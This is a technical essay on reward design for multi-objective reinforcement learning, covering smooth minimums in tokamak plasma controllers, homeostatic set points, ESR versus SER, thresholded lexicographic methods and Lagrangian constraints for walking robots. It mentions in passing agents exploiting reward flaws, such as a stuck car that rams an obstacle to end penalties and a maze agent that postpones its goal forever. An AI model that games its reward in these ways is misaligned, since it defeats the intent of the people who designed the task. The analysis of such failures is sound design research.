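The fixed weights $w_i$ can't easily correct a poor choice of scale. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.9 for the outline and 0.2 for the current, tripling the outline's weight raises the plain average from 0.55 to 0.73 but SmoothMax only from 0.22 to 0.26. The effect of the fixed weights shrinks toward zero as $\alpha$ becomes more negative. A designer who cares more about the outline has to set that priority in the outline's conversion curve, by deciding how large an outline error is as bad as a given error in the current.

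A common scale is easy to find when the components are copies of the same task, but there is no obvious one for amperes and centimetres. *Wasserstein Policy Optimization* also trains one agent to control up to five simulated humanoid bodies at once and combines their rewards using SmoothMax with a negative $\alpha$, which gives the agent an incentive to help the bodies that are doing worst. It puts the rewards on a common scale by dividing each one by the highest reward that any agent earned with a single body.

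In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation for the start-up of a plasma in EAST, a Chinese tokamak. They had to put about ten quantities on one scale, so they score each component as $1/(1+(d/\gamma)^2)$, where $d$ is its error and the margin $\gamma$ is the error at which the score is one half. They combine the scores using SmoothMax with a parameter of −5, which makes it a smooth minimum. They argue that a weighted sum would let the policy trade one objective for another, whereas a policy trained on the smooth minimum satisfies all of them to a comparable degree.

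The margins determine what counts as comparable, and here they are wide. The margin for the X-points is 30 cm, so the typical error of about 8 cm scores 0.93. The margin for the plasma's density is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest density targets, and the typical density error scores 0.99. When all scores lie between 0.93 and 1, the heaviest weight is at most 1.4 times the lightest, so the smooth minimum is almost a plain average. Adishchev and colleagues suggest that tighter margins and longer training would make the control more accurate.

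### Reading the components of a minimum

With a weighted sum, a designer can see how much each component adds to the total. With a minimum, the designer can tell from the component scores which target is binding, meaning which one currently holds the reward down. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, perfecting the second raises a strict minimum by 0.7, and perfecting the first adds nothing. If both scores are 0.2, perfecting either one alone adds nothing but perfecting both adds 0.8, and no division of that 0.8 between the two targets describes what each contributes.

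With a smooth minimum, the derivatives above do give the value of a small improvement in each score, and they always add up to 1. For SmoothMax at −5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2, they are −0.07 and 1.07. They hold only near the current scores, so a designer who uses them to add up the effects of large changes will get the wrong answer.

Knowing the binding target can still be useful. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained controllers with SmoothMax at −5 on three scores, for the outline, the centre of the plasma and the X-point, and tested them on DIII-D. Their later controllers usually kept the outline within 1.2 cm of its target and the centre within 0.7 cm, but the X-point was typically off by about 4 cm vertically. On the scoring curve from training, these errors score about 0.78, 0.87 and 0.37, so the X-point is the binding target.

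Increasing the weight on the X-point probably wouldn't have helped much. Subbotin and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to differences between the simulator and the real plasma. The X-point is sensitive to how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, and they didn't control that distribution during training. The component scores point to the X-point, but finding the cause required knowledge of the physics.

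If the worst-met target changes during a run, average scores can hide the failures, as they did for the coin-tossing robot. The failures would show up in a log of how often each target scored lowest.

### Minimum against sum

Neither Degrave and colleagues nor Tracey and colleagues appears to have trained the same controller on a plain sum for comparison. The follow-up varied the conversion curves but kept the combiner. The precise version of the TCV task in *Wasserstein Policy Optimization* changes $\alpha$ and the curves together, so their effects can't be separated there either. Controllers trained on these rewards can work well, as their accuracy on TCV and DIII-D shows, but a weighted sum of the same scores might have worked too, particularly where $\alpha$ was close to 0 or all the targets could be met at once.

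Some of the effect that researchers credit to the combiner may come from the conversion curves. A curve that flattens out near a perfect score gives the agent little reason to perfect a target that is already well met, even if the scores are simply added. But a high score on one target can still compensate for a low score on another. The plain average rates scores of 0.9 and 0.2 above scores of 0.5 and 0.5, while SmoothMax at −5 gives the uneven pair 0.22 and the balanced pair 0.50.

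Some designers also add terms outside the minimum, which allows compensation again. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) combines tracking errors using a smooth maximum, to emphasise the worst-controlled quantities, and adds a separate penalty for commands that would make a coil's current cross zero repeatedly.

In the task Adishchev and colleagues studied, the plasma starts against the inner wall and must later detach from it and form two X-points. An agent could earn a good reward without ever attempting this change, so they deliberately add 1 point for each step after the plasma has made it. The smooth minimum never exceeds 1, so each step's bonus is worth at least as much as perfect tracking. Ignoring discounting, an agent whose tracking reward drops by 0.5 for 50 steps recovers the loss with 25 steps of bonus.

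The controller formed the X-points in 86% of 1,024 simulated scenarios and still had them at the end in 58%. Around the transition, it stretched the plasma much faster and further than its targets specified, as did nearly all the versions Adishchev and colleagues trained. They had intended the bonus to permit short deviations of this kind, and they think the extra stretching may make the transition smoother and more stable.

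## Thresholds and set points, and when in time they apply

Much like the plasma controllers, an animal's body must keep several quantities near their targets at the same time. Biologists call this homeostasis, and they call each target a set point.

Suppose a simulated animal has to manage its water, salt and warmth. Each level runs from 0 to 100 with a set point of 50, and the animal dies if any level falls below 20. (Too much of any of them can also kill, but this example uses only the lower limits.) A reward that adds up the levels gives 150 points when all three are at 50. It gives 160 points to an animal with 100 water, 50 salt and 10 warmth, which has frozen to death, because the 50 points of extra water outweigh the 40 points of missing warmth.

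### Needs as criteria to satisfy

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that a bodily need is a criterion to satisfy, whereas a reward is an amount to maximise. They accept that a single reward can cover several needs, but see the lethal limit as the obstacle. They compare this limit to the survival test in some evolutionary algorithms, which keep every candidate that passes and give no credit for passing by a wide margin.

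Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a budget. If foraging every day carries twice the permitted risk, the best plan may be to forage on half the days, chosen at random. No single reward makes this plan better than both foraging every day and never foraging, because the average reward from a random mixture of two policies lies between the average rewards from each.

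That works for a budget on average risk, but not for a lethal limit, because warmth on other nights can't make up for freezing to death on one. If the state includes the three levels, a designer can give 1 point for each step the animal is alive and nothing after its death. This is an ordinary Markov reward, and it favours the policy with the longest expected life. Levels above 20 earn nothing extra, so a safety margin has value only because it makes death less likely.

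The drawback is that the animal learns about cold only by dying of it, because the reward is the same at a level of 21 as at 50 and doesn't fall as the level nears the limit.

### What a set-point penalty fixes

The usual repair is to penalise the distance from each set point. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes a standard version in which the animal's drive $D$ measures how far its body is from the set points, and the reward is proportional to the fall in drive at each step:

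$$r_t=D(s_t)-D(s_{t+1})$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, these rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_t=D(s_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}D(s_t),$$

so the animal maximises its return by keeping its drive low throughout its life. Without discounting, everything cancels except the first and last values. An animal that goes hungry for a year and eats on the last day would then score as well as one that was never hungry.

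A set-point penalty removes the incentive to collect a surplus, but one need can still compensate for another if the drive adds up the distances from each set point. Suppose an animal has three needs, each with a set point of 50. With warmth at 10 and the other two levels at 50, the animal is dead and the total distance is 40. With all three levels at 35, it is alive but scores worse, because the total distance is 45. Capping each level at 50 and adding the levels gives the same wrong order, with 110 points for the dead animal and 105 for the living one.

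Squaring the distances corrects this case, since 40² is 1,600 and three times 15² is only 675, but it fails closer to the limit. An animal with warmth at 19 and everything else perfect has a squared distance of 961, while a living animal with all three levels at 30 has 1,200. Higher powers produce fewer of these errors. As the power grows, only the largest distance counts, which is equivalent to taking the minimum.

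Applying the penalty at every step creates another problem if death ends the run. Death also ends the penalties, so an animal with no prospect of getting warm scores higher by dying at once, like the stuck car that rams an obstacle to end the penalties for waiting.

Some researchers keep the needs separate. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes an agent whose sub-agents each learn to meet one need and compete to choose the next action. Hamidi and Deacon cite experiments in which such agents did better than single-reward agents in complex, changing environments.

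### When to apply the rule

Taking the minimum stops one need from compensating for another, but the designer still has to decide what to take the minimum of. Suppose the animal can gather one unit of water or one unit of salt at each step, never both, and only the scarcer good counts. Over 100 steps, the result depends on when the rule applies:

| Behaviour | Minimum at each step, then added up | Minimum of each run's totals, then averaged | Minimum of the average totals |
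|---|---|---|---|
| Gather only water | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Toss a coin once, then gather only that good | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0 | 46 | 50 |

One of the two amounts is 0 at every step, so the per-step minimum is always 0 and can't distinguish between these policies. The minimum of the totals after $T$ steps is $T/2$ for alternating. For the single coin toss, it is $T/2$ if we average the totals across runs before taking the minimum, but 0 if we take the minimum within each run, for the same reason as in the earlier coin tosses between progress and care.

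Multi-objective reinforcement learning has names for the last two columns. If $\mathbf R$ is the list of totals for a run and $u$ is the utility function that turns the list into one number, then

$$\text{SER}=u\bigl(\mathbb E[\mathbf R]\bigr),\qquad \text{ESR}=\mathbb E\bigl[u(\mathbf R)\bigr].$$

The scalarised expected return (SER) is the utility of the expected return, and the expected scalarised return (ESR) is the expected utility of the return. According to *AETDICE* (2026), the utility function in SER is typically concave, with diminishing returns, to encourage balance between the objectives' average returns. With a concave function, ESR cannot exceed SER, but it can be far lower. Peng, Tian and Fain point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (2025) that a policy can be optimal under SER and still score 0 under ESR.

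*It's a matter of timescale* gives an example for each choice. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average power use and average delay, so SER fits. A patient goes through a treatment once and needs that one outcome to be good, which calls for ESR. A rule for each step suits car collisions, because the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many gentle impacts don't add up to a violent one.

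A rule at each step makes sense for the animal if it applies to the levels in the body. The water level is already a running total of what the animal has drunk minus what it has lost. If the rule applied to each step's intake instead, the animal would have to drink and eat salt at every moment.

### Several limits at once

Some problems have limits on more than one timescale. In an experiment from *It's a matter of timescale*, three workers share three toxic tasks for 30 days. A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task (70, 25 or 10) multiplied by one minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), plus noise. Each worker's score falls smoothly from 1 to 0 around a daily dose limit of 25 and a monthly limit of 400.

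If the most skilled worker always takes the most toxic task and the least skilled takes the mildest, the daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8. Nobody exceeds the daily limit, but the most skilled worker receives 525 over the month. Training on the daily limit alone produced a similar schedule, in which workers rarely switched tasks. Training by ESR on the monthly limit produced a rotation that kept everyone's monthly dose near 400, with some days over the daily limit. Training by SER protected the two more skilled workers and left the least skilled unprotected. A fourth method multiplied the utilities for a day, a month and the long-run average, and it left the least skilled worker unprotected even more often.

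The limits are slightly too strict for all three workers to meet. Without noise, the most equal schedule gives each worker about 406 a month. But the sacrifice of one worker also comes from addition, because each utility function first sums the three workers' scores. Keeping everyone at 400 scores 1.5 out of 3. Giving the least skilled worker the most toxic task every day scores over 1.9, because the other two workers score almost 1 each. Taking the minimum of the workers' scores instead of the sum would reverse that order.

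The same figures cast doubt on the comparison between ESR and SER. A month's total doses vary little from run to run under a fixed schedule, so the sacrifice scores over 1.9 by either criterion. The ESR rotation was therefore not the best policy under ESR, and the difference between the schedules may come from the learning algorithms rather than the criteria.

### Remembering what the agent has gathered

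An agent judged by ESR has to remember the rewards it has already earned. Peng and colleagues give an example in which the utility is the product of two reward totals, and the agent can earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0) in the rest of the run. If it has earned nothing so far, the first option is better, with a product of 1 against 0. But if it has already earned (0, 10), the first option leads to (1, 11) and a product of 11, while the second leads to (10, 10) and a product of 100.

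Their other example is a taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps left. It can give three rides in A, two in B after driving there, or one in each. To give one in each, it must take a passenger in the first step and drive to B in the second. It is in A at the start of both steps, so its location alone can't determine what it should do.

An agent judged by SER needs no such memory, since a policy that uses only the current state can always produce the same averages. In the table above, tossing a coin at every step reaches the SER maximum of 50 without memory, but it averages 46 by ESR because chance makes one good scarcer in almost every run. An animal that remembers its totals can correct the imbalance during the run.

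SER poses a different difficulty because the right reward depends on the policy. If a policy gathers mostly water on average, salt is worth more, and its value changes when the policy does. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) handles this for utilities that are smooth concave functions of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Its algorithm estimates these frequencies, calculates how much a small increase in each would add to the utility, and uses those amounts as a temporary reward to improve the policy a little. It then repeats these steps with the new policy.

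Noise makes this harder, because a non-linear function of an estimate can be wrong on average even when the estimate is right on average. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a method that corrects this bias in problems with several expected returns. The number of samples it needs to get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, the same rate as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

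### Planning with running totals

For ESR, Peng and colleagues restore a form of the Bellman equation by adding two things to the state: the totals so far, $\mathbf R$, and the number of steps left, $t$. Without discounting, the best achievable expected utility is

$$V(s,\mathbf R,t)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V\bigl(s',\,\mathbf R+\mathbf r(s,a),\,t-1\bigr),$$

with $V(s,\mathbf R,0)=W(\mathbf R)$, where $W$ is the utility function. The agent applies $W$ once, at the end of the run, and works backwards from there. It doesn't need to know the order in which it gathered things, so all histories with the same totals can share one entry in the table.

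Totals can still take a huge number of values, so the algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), rounds each one down to a multiple of a step size $\alpha$. The running time grows in proportion to

$$|S|^2\,|A|\,(T/\alpha)^d$$

for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, $T$ steps and $d$ components. With 100 steps and $\alpha=1$, there are about 10,000 combinations of totals for two components and about 10 billion for five.

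Peng and colleagues prove that for any $\epsilon$, a small enough $\alpha$ gives a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, if tiny changes in the totals cause only tiny changes in $W$. The minimum and many smoothed versions of the product meet this condition, but a lethal limit doesn't, because rounding a total down from 20 to 19.9 changes the outcome from alive to dead.

In their main experiment, a taxi on a 15 by 15 grid served two to five queues of passengers for 100 steps. They compared RAVI with an equal-weight sum, two methods that switch between queues at fixed intervals, and an earlier learning algorithm that also takes past rewards into account.

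| Utility and number of queues | RAVI | Best alternative | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 0 |
| Geometric mean, 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Minimum, 2 | 3.00 | 4.07 | 0 |
| Minimum, 3 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 0 |
| Minimum, 5 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 |

The equal-weight sum got 0 because it left at least one queue unserved. RAVI did better than every alternative on the geometric mean, but with two queues it clearly lost to a simple switching method on the minimum. A near-optimal planner shouldn't lose to a fixed rota. RAVI may have lost because the experiments used $\alpha=1$, which is much coarser than the guarantee requires.

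A second environment had a soft threshold. An agent collected up to six resources among enemies, with no penalty for damage $D$ up to 2 and a penalty of $(D-2)^3$ beyond that. Damage of 3 therefore offset one resource, while damage of 4 offset eight, more than the grid held. RAVI's average score was 3.4, and the best alternative's was 1.4. Both environments were deterministic, so these experiments test the memory of past totals but not how well RAVI handles randomness.

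### Thresholds in order of importance

Designers can also rank the thresholds. The animal might first secure enough water, then enough salt, and use any remaining time to explore. Thresholded lexicographic ordering does this by capping every objective except the last at its threshold and comparing policies on each objective in order, so water beyond its threshold never outweighs salt. MaxSat, by contrast, only counts how many thresholds a policy meets.

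Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning tries to learn such a policy by estimating a separate Q-value for each objective. In each state, it keeps the actions whose value for the first objective reaches the threshold, or the best one if none does. It filters the remaining actions the same way for the second objective, and so on, then chooses the one with the highest value for the last objective.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can fail in a nine-square maze. The goal is two squares above the start with a bad tile between them, and a detour along the side takes four steps instead of two. The first priority is reaching the goal, which earns a reward $R$, and the second is avoiding bad tiles, so the best policy is to take the detour.

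The first step of the detour has a discounted value of $\gamma^3R$, so the agent will take it only if the threshold is no higher than that. But on the last square before the goal, walking into the wall has a value of $\gamma R$, since the agent could still reach the goal on the next step. This also meets the threshold and touches no bad tile, so the agent can put off reaching the goal for ever. With a threshold of $R$, only the final step meets it, so the agent takes the quickest route everywhere else and walks over the bad tile.

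Another version keeps every action whose value is within some slack $\delta$ of the best. The slack must be at least $R\gamma(1-\gamma^2)$ to permit the detour and less than $R(1-\gamma)$ to rule out walking into the wall. It can meet both conditions only if $\gamma+\gamma^2<1$, which requires a discount factor below about 0.62, but designers normally choose one close to 1.

The same methods also fail when the aim is to avoid only the worst tiles in a longer maze. These tiles lie near the start and near the goal, with milder ones between them, and every detour takes two extra steps. Because values rise towards the goal, a fixed threshold low enough to permit the first detour permits all the later ones, while slack large enough for the last detour permits all the earlier ones.

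In the first maze, the Q-value assumes that the agent will head straight for the goal from the next step onwards, but the agent doesn't do this. Tercan and Prabhu tried calculating the first objective's value from the action that the second objective would select. This removed the endless delay but made the values oscillate. Once walking into the wall passes the threshold, the agent would choose it, so the action's value falls until it fails the threshold, and then the value rises again.

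To handle thresholds on accumulated amounts, they include the remaining budget in the state. In their example, a driver's company refunds highway tolls up to a fixed budget. The state is the current city and the money left, and the only reward comes at the end of the trip. It equals the pleasure of the destination if the driver stayed within budget, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the overspend. They prove that this single reward ranks trips exactly as the original two objectives do. Training may still be hard, because until the agent learns to stay within budget, it is penalized whenever it finishes a trip, so it may avoid finishing any.

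The budget method is applied to each trip, whereas their general definition applies the thresholds to expected returns, so the two can differ when tolls or routes depend on chance. With several ranked thresholds, the designer also has to find out how many can be met at once, for example by adding them one at a time. Tercan and Prabhu note that it is hard to tell an impossible combination from one that the agent is slow to learn.

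Their main solution, Lexicographic REINFORCE, adjusts the policy directly instead of using Q-values. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold. If an adjustment would harm a more important objective, the algorithm rotates the adjustment towards the direction that improves the more important one, by an angle that includes a safety margin.

In a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. Where reaching the goal came first, as in the nine-square example, 4 of 10 did. In a third test, the agent had to find a particular fruit in a branching tree, with six nutrients as objectives. Thresholded Q-learning failed, and the new method succeeded only with a suitable safety margin. The new method can solve problems that thresholded Q-learning can't, but it isn't yet reliable even in small mazes.

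### Language models holding a set point

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep a quantity near a target when the instructions and feedback are in plain text. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add to a level that also changed at random by between −5 and +3. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added. At every step when the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points per unit of distance. In a harder version, the model managed two independent levels at once.

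Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each had 10 trials. In some trials the model did well to the end, but in many it behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then began adding larger and larger amounts, neglecting one of the two levels, or repeating its earlier actions regardless of the feedback. The models could wait and add nothing when there was only one level and it was too high, but they had trouble doing so with two levels, even though neither level affected the other.

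A badly designed sum can't explain these failures. The models received each reward separately, with no total, and overshooting would have lowered any sensible total anyway. The penalty for a level 11 units too high is 110 points per step, while the unit that took it past the limit added 1 point. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models imitate their own past actions, since each prompt included the full history. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would drift.

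*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a design closer to ordinary engineering. Five models had to make a temperature follow a changing target for about six hours. Every minute, they chose an action based on the current temperature, the surrounding temperature and the target. Some prompts also asked them to use the heater or the fan as little as possible. The two best performers, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o, then got a simulator for testing actions over the next ten minutes before committing to one.

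## Walking robots with limits in place of penalties

Walking robots also have to keep many quantities within bounds, and their designers usually use penalties for this. The controller is typically a neural network trained in simulation with a reward that covers the robot's speed, motor effort, joint range and smoothness of steps. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) count between 6 and 14 reward terms in earlier controllers and say that tuning the weights often takes months.

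Many of these terms stand in for limits the engineer already knows, such as the maximum torque of a motor. Under a weighted sum, the robot can offset the penalty for overloading a motor by following its commands more closely.

### Replacing reward terms with limits

Kim and colleagues kept three reward terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned everything else into 11 limits. Six restrict how often something undesirable happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range, a body part other than the feet touching the ground, or a foot missing the rhythm of the gait. The other five restrict averages, including how fast the feet slip and how differently the left and right sides move.

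Researchers trained controllers for seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kg. From one robot to the next, they changed only one reward weight, the one on torque, and adjusted several limits to the robot's size. For comparison, they tuned a reward with 12 terms and no limits for a robot called Raibo, then used it on a robot twice as heavy. The second robot followed commands poorly because the sizes of the reward terms had changed with the robot.

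In hardware tests, two of the robots walked over slippery hills, stairs and loose planks. In 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, joints were outside their position range 0.7% of the time and over their torque limit 0.2%, both below the 2.5% that the limits allowed.

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, reduced the reward to following the velocity command. More than 60 limits cover the rest, because each joint and foot of their quadruped, Solo-12, has its own. They include 3 newton metres (Nm) of torque per joint and 50 newtons of force per foot. Breaking a limit cancels a share of all the reward the robot could still earn, which is a graded version of CaRL's terminations. The share at step $t$ is

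$$\delta_t=\max_i\;p_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{v_{i,t}}{v_i^{\max}}\right),$$

where $v_{i,t}$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $v_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the worst recent excess, and $p_i$ is the largest share that limit $i$ can cancel. Suppose $p_i$ is 0.25 for torque and the worst recent excess is 2 Nm. A joint that reaches 4 Nm is 1 Nm over, so the robot loses 12.5% of its future reward. Once training has brought the worst excess down to 1 Nm, the same violation cancels 25%.

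The designers chose $p_i$ for two groups of limits instead of choosing 60 separate weights. It is 1 for dangerous collisions and foot forces, and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for all other limits. When they set it to 1 for every limit, the robot learned nothing, presumably because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit. According to *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), this method handles large sets of limits with negligible overhead, whereas earlier methods became unstable as the set grew.

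The real Solo-12 climbed stairs, a slope and a platform almost as high as itself in 79% of attempts, and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. When the velocity command was also a limit, success rose to 91% and torque violations to 1.7%, so there was still a trade-off between completing the task and staying within the torque limit. A third version applied the limits on walking style everywhere, although Chane-Sane and colleagues had designed them for flat ground. It succeeded only 34% of the time, since a robot that must keep its body level can't climb onto a platform.

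### A price on each cost

A constrained decision problem asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep other expected totals within set limits. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the usual reference. In symbols,

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_k(\pi)\le d_k\ \text{ for every cost } k,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_k$ is the expected total of cost $k$, and $d_k$ is its limit. (ConSat has a similar structure, but it also ranks the policies that fail the limit.)

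The Lagrangian method turns this into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems:

1. Give each cost a price $\lambda_k$, usually starting at 0.
2. Train the policy on the reward minus each cost times its price.
3. Measure the costs, then raise the price of any cost above its limit and lower the price of any cost below it, but never below 0.
4. Repeat from step 2.

With a step size $\eta$, the third step is

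$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_k-d_k)\bigr).$$

Suppose policy A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, policy B has a reward of 2 and no cost, and the limit is 1. The best answer follows A a quarter of the time, which costs exactly 1 and earns $0.25\times10+0.75\times2=4$. At price $\lambda$, A scores $10-4\lambda$ and B scores 2, so they tie at a price of 2. Below that price the sum picks A, and above it the sum picks B. With $\eta=0.3$, training goes like this:

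| Price | Policy chosen | Cost minus limit | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | +3 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | A | +3 | 1.8 |
| 1.8 | A | +3 | 2.7 |
| 2.7 | B | −1 | 2.4 |
| 2.4 | B | −1 | 2.1 |
| 2.1 | B | −1 | 1.8 |

The last four rows then repeat forever. A appears in one of every four rounds, so the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 4. But an engineer who stops training at any point gets either A, which breaks the limit, or B, which earns only half the achievable reward.

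Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that if the weight on each limit keeps changing, the agent's long-run behaviour meets the limits and comes close to the best reward, but the policy need not settle on the best one. Their example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base, a policy that never randomises always goes to the same region and neglects the other. They therefore train one policy that takes the current weights as an input, and keep updating the weights after training. The weight for a neglected region rises until the robot goes there, so the weights serve as a memory of where the robot has been.

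### How a limit differs from the right penalty

Even if a designer knew that the correct penalty weight was 2, fixing it there would make A, B and every mixture of them score the same. The limit singles out the mixture of one part A to three parts B, which no fixed weight can do.

A limit and a well-chosen penalty lead to the same behavior when the robot can choose from a smooth range of policies with diminishing returns. Suppose it can incur any cost $c$ and earns a reward of $4\sqrt c$. It chooses $c=1$ under either a limit of 1 or a penalty of 2 per unit of cost, because $4\sqrt c-2c$ is highest there. If a better motor then doubles the reward at every cost, the robot still chooses $c=1$ under the limit but chooses $c=4$ under the old penalty. The penalty that matches the limit depends on how much reward an extra unit of cost brings.

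A limit in physical units is easier to set than a penalty weight, because the right weight depends on the robot, the task and all the other weights. An engineer can find a motor's maximum torque on its data sheet, and Kim and colleagues read joint limits automatically from the file that describes each robot.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot learning to trot. With penalties, they needed nine rounds of training to stop its body hitting the ground, its feet slipping and its gait drifting. A weight of 10,000 on slipping fixed the slipping but lowered the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so they reduced the weight to 1,000. With limits, they needed three rounds, one for each problem, and the final speed reward was slightly higher. The count of nine depends on the weights they guessed, which often changed by a factor of 100 at a time. Still, it is easier to picture feet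 slipping at 0.1 metres per second than to guess that slipping needs a weight of 1,000.

### Energy and smoothness on humanoid robots

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct recent comparison of a weighted penalty with a limit. They trained BRUCE, a two-legged robot 70 cm tall, to walk at 0.1 metres per second. They first tried nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1 on an energy penalty. The low weights left energy use high, and the high ones made the robot fall.

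They then replaced the penalty with a limit of 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts, and used the Lagrangian method, which adjusts a multiplier on energy use during training. (Their printed update has the wrong sign and would lower the multiplier when the robot is over the limit.) Energy use settled near 60 joules whether the step size for the multiplier was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. On the real robot, at about 0.12 metres per second, the motors used 1.75 watts on average. The controller trained with a penalty used 3.91 watts, and a conventional planner based on a physical model used 9.12 watts.

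The limit removed one difficult weight, but the reward still had 12 other weighted terms. Huang and colleagues also had to search for the limit. They started from the roughly 100 joules that the penalty-trained robot used, tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules, and chose 60 as the best compromise between saving energy and staying upright. The 60-joule figure was not itself a requirement. If the goal was to walk using as little energy as possible without falling, minimising energy under a limit on falls would have expressed it more directly.

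Adding limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance made the robot fall much sooner, and none of the three algorithms they tested met the self-collision limit. They had set the extra limits at levels that the controller with two limits had already reached, so a policy that roughly met all five existed, but training didn't find it. They suggest this is because a humanoid has far fewer workable movements than a quadruped. That can't be the whole explanation, since Kim and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot, Atlas, with 11 limits.

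In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) set separate limits for the arms and legs of a Unitree G1 humanoid to keep its motion smooth. They based the limits on measurements of an existing controller. Their method extends CaT by cancelling some future reward once a joint reaches 70% of its limit.

| Average joint acceleration in simulation | Arms | Legs |
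|---|---|---|
| Basic smoothness penalty | 19.4 | 44.6 |
| Fuller set of smoothness rewards | 7.3 | 16.8 |
| CaT | 7.2 | 25.8 |

Their own method reduced the figure for the arms to 3.8. But CaT, which also uses limits, did no better than the fuller set of rewards on the arms and clearly worse on the legs, so turning a penalty into a limit isn't enough to make a robot move more smoothly.

### What a limit on average cost permits

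A limit on expected cost still allows individual runs to exceed it. If a fall that destroys the robot has a cost of 1,000 and happens in one run out of a thousand, its expected cost is 1, which satisfies a limit of 1. Similarly, if the robot chooses between A and B at the start of each run, the mixture meets the limit on average, but a quarter of the runs have a cost of four times the limit.

Stricter limits leave less room for A. The table assumes that every run of A costs exactly 4:

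| Limit | Largest share of runs with A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost is at most 1 | 25% | 4.0 |
| At most 5% of runs cost more than 1 | 5% | 2.4 |
| The worst 10% of runs cost at most 1 on average | 2.5% | 2.2 |
| Every run costs at most 1 | 0% | 2.0 |

The robot can do better by switching policies during a run. If reward and cost build up evenly, it can follow A for the first quarter of every run and B for the rest, so that each run costs exactly 1 and still earns 4. It then needs its running cost in the state, like the driver with a toll budget. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses this approach for the first three kinds of limit in the table.

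*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a stricter method by Sootla and colleagues, which aims to keep every run within budget by making the reward minus infinity once the budget has run out. But if bad luck can use up the budget whatever the policy, every policy's average reward is minus infinity, as with the logarithm of a zero penalty factor.

A limit on each run's total still lets quiet periods make up for violent ones. For example, torque can average 2 Nm while reaching 20 Nm in one step out of 20. Kim et al. and Chane-Sane et al. prevent this by counting the steps that break a limit, but they restrict that count only on average. Kim et al. allow 2.5% of steps to break the limit because, they explain, a count of zero is hard to achieve when the policy and the environment are both random. At 100 decisions a second, that would allow the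 robot's body to hit the ground in 150 steps of every minute.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives every state its own multiplier, which weights violations of the safety constraint there, so that caution in one state doesn't make up for danger in another. A neural network has to estimate these multipliers, and it can wrongly penalize safe states near hazards.

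An action filter, or shield, checks each action before the robot carries it out and substitutes a safe one if necessary. For torque this is simple, because the filter can reduce any command above 3 Nm to 3 Nm, whatever the policy has learned. Preventing falls is harder, because the filter has to predict whether the robot will still have a safe action available after the current one, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that prediction. Filters can also conflict, because suddenly cutting torque in the middle of a jump may make the robot fall.

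### Limits out of reach and prices that swing

Suppose the limit is 1 but even the most cautious policy reaches 1.5. With a step size of 0.3, the Lagrange multiplier then rises by at least 0.15 every round, and the reward has less and less influence on the policy. A fixed penalty gives no warning of this problem, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a multiplier that keeps growing is a useful sign that the limit may be impossible to meet.

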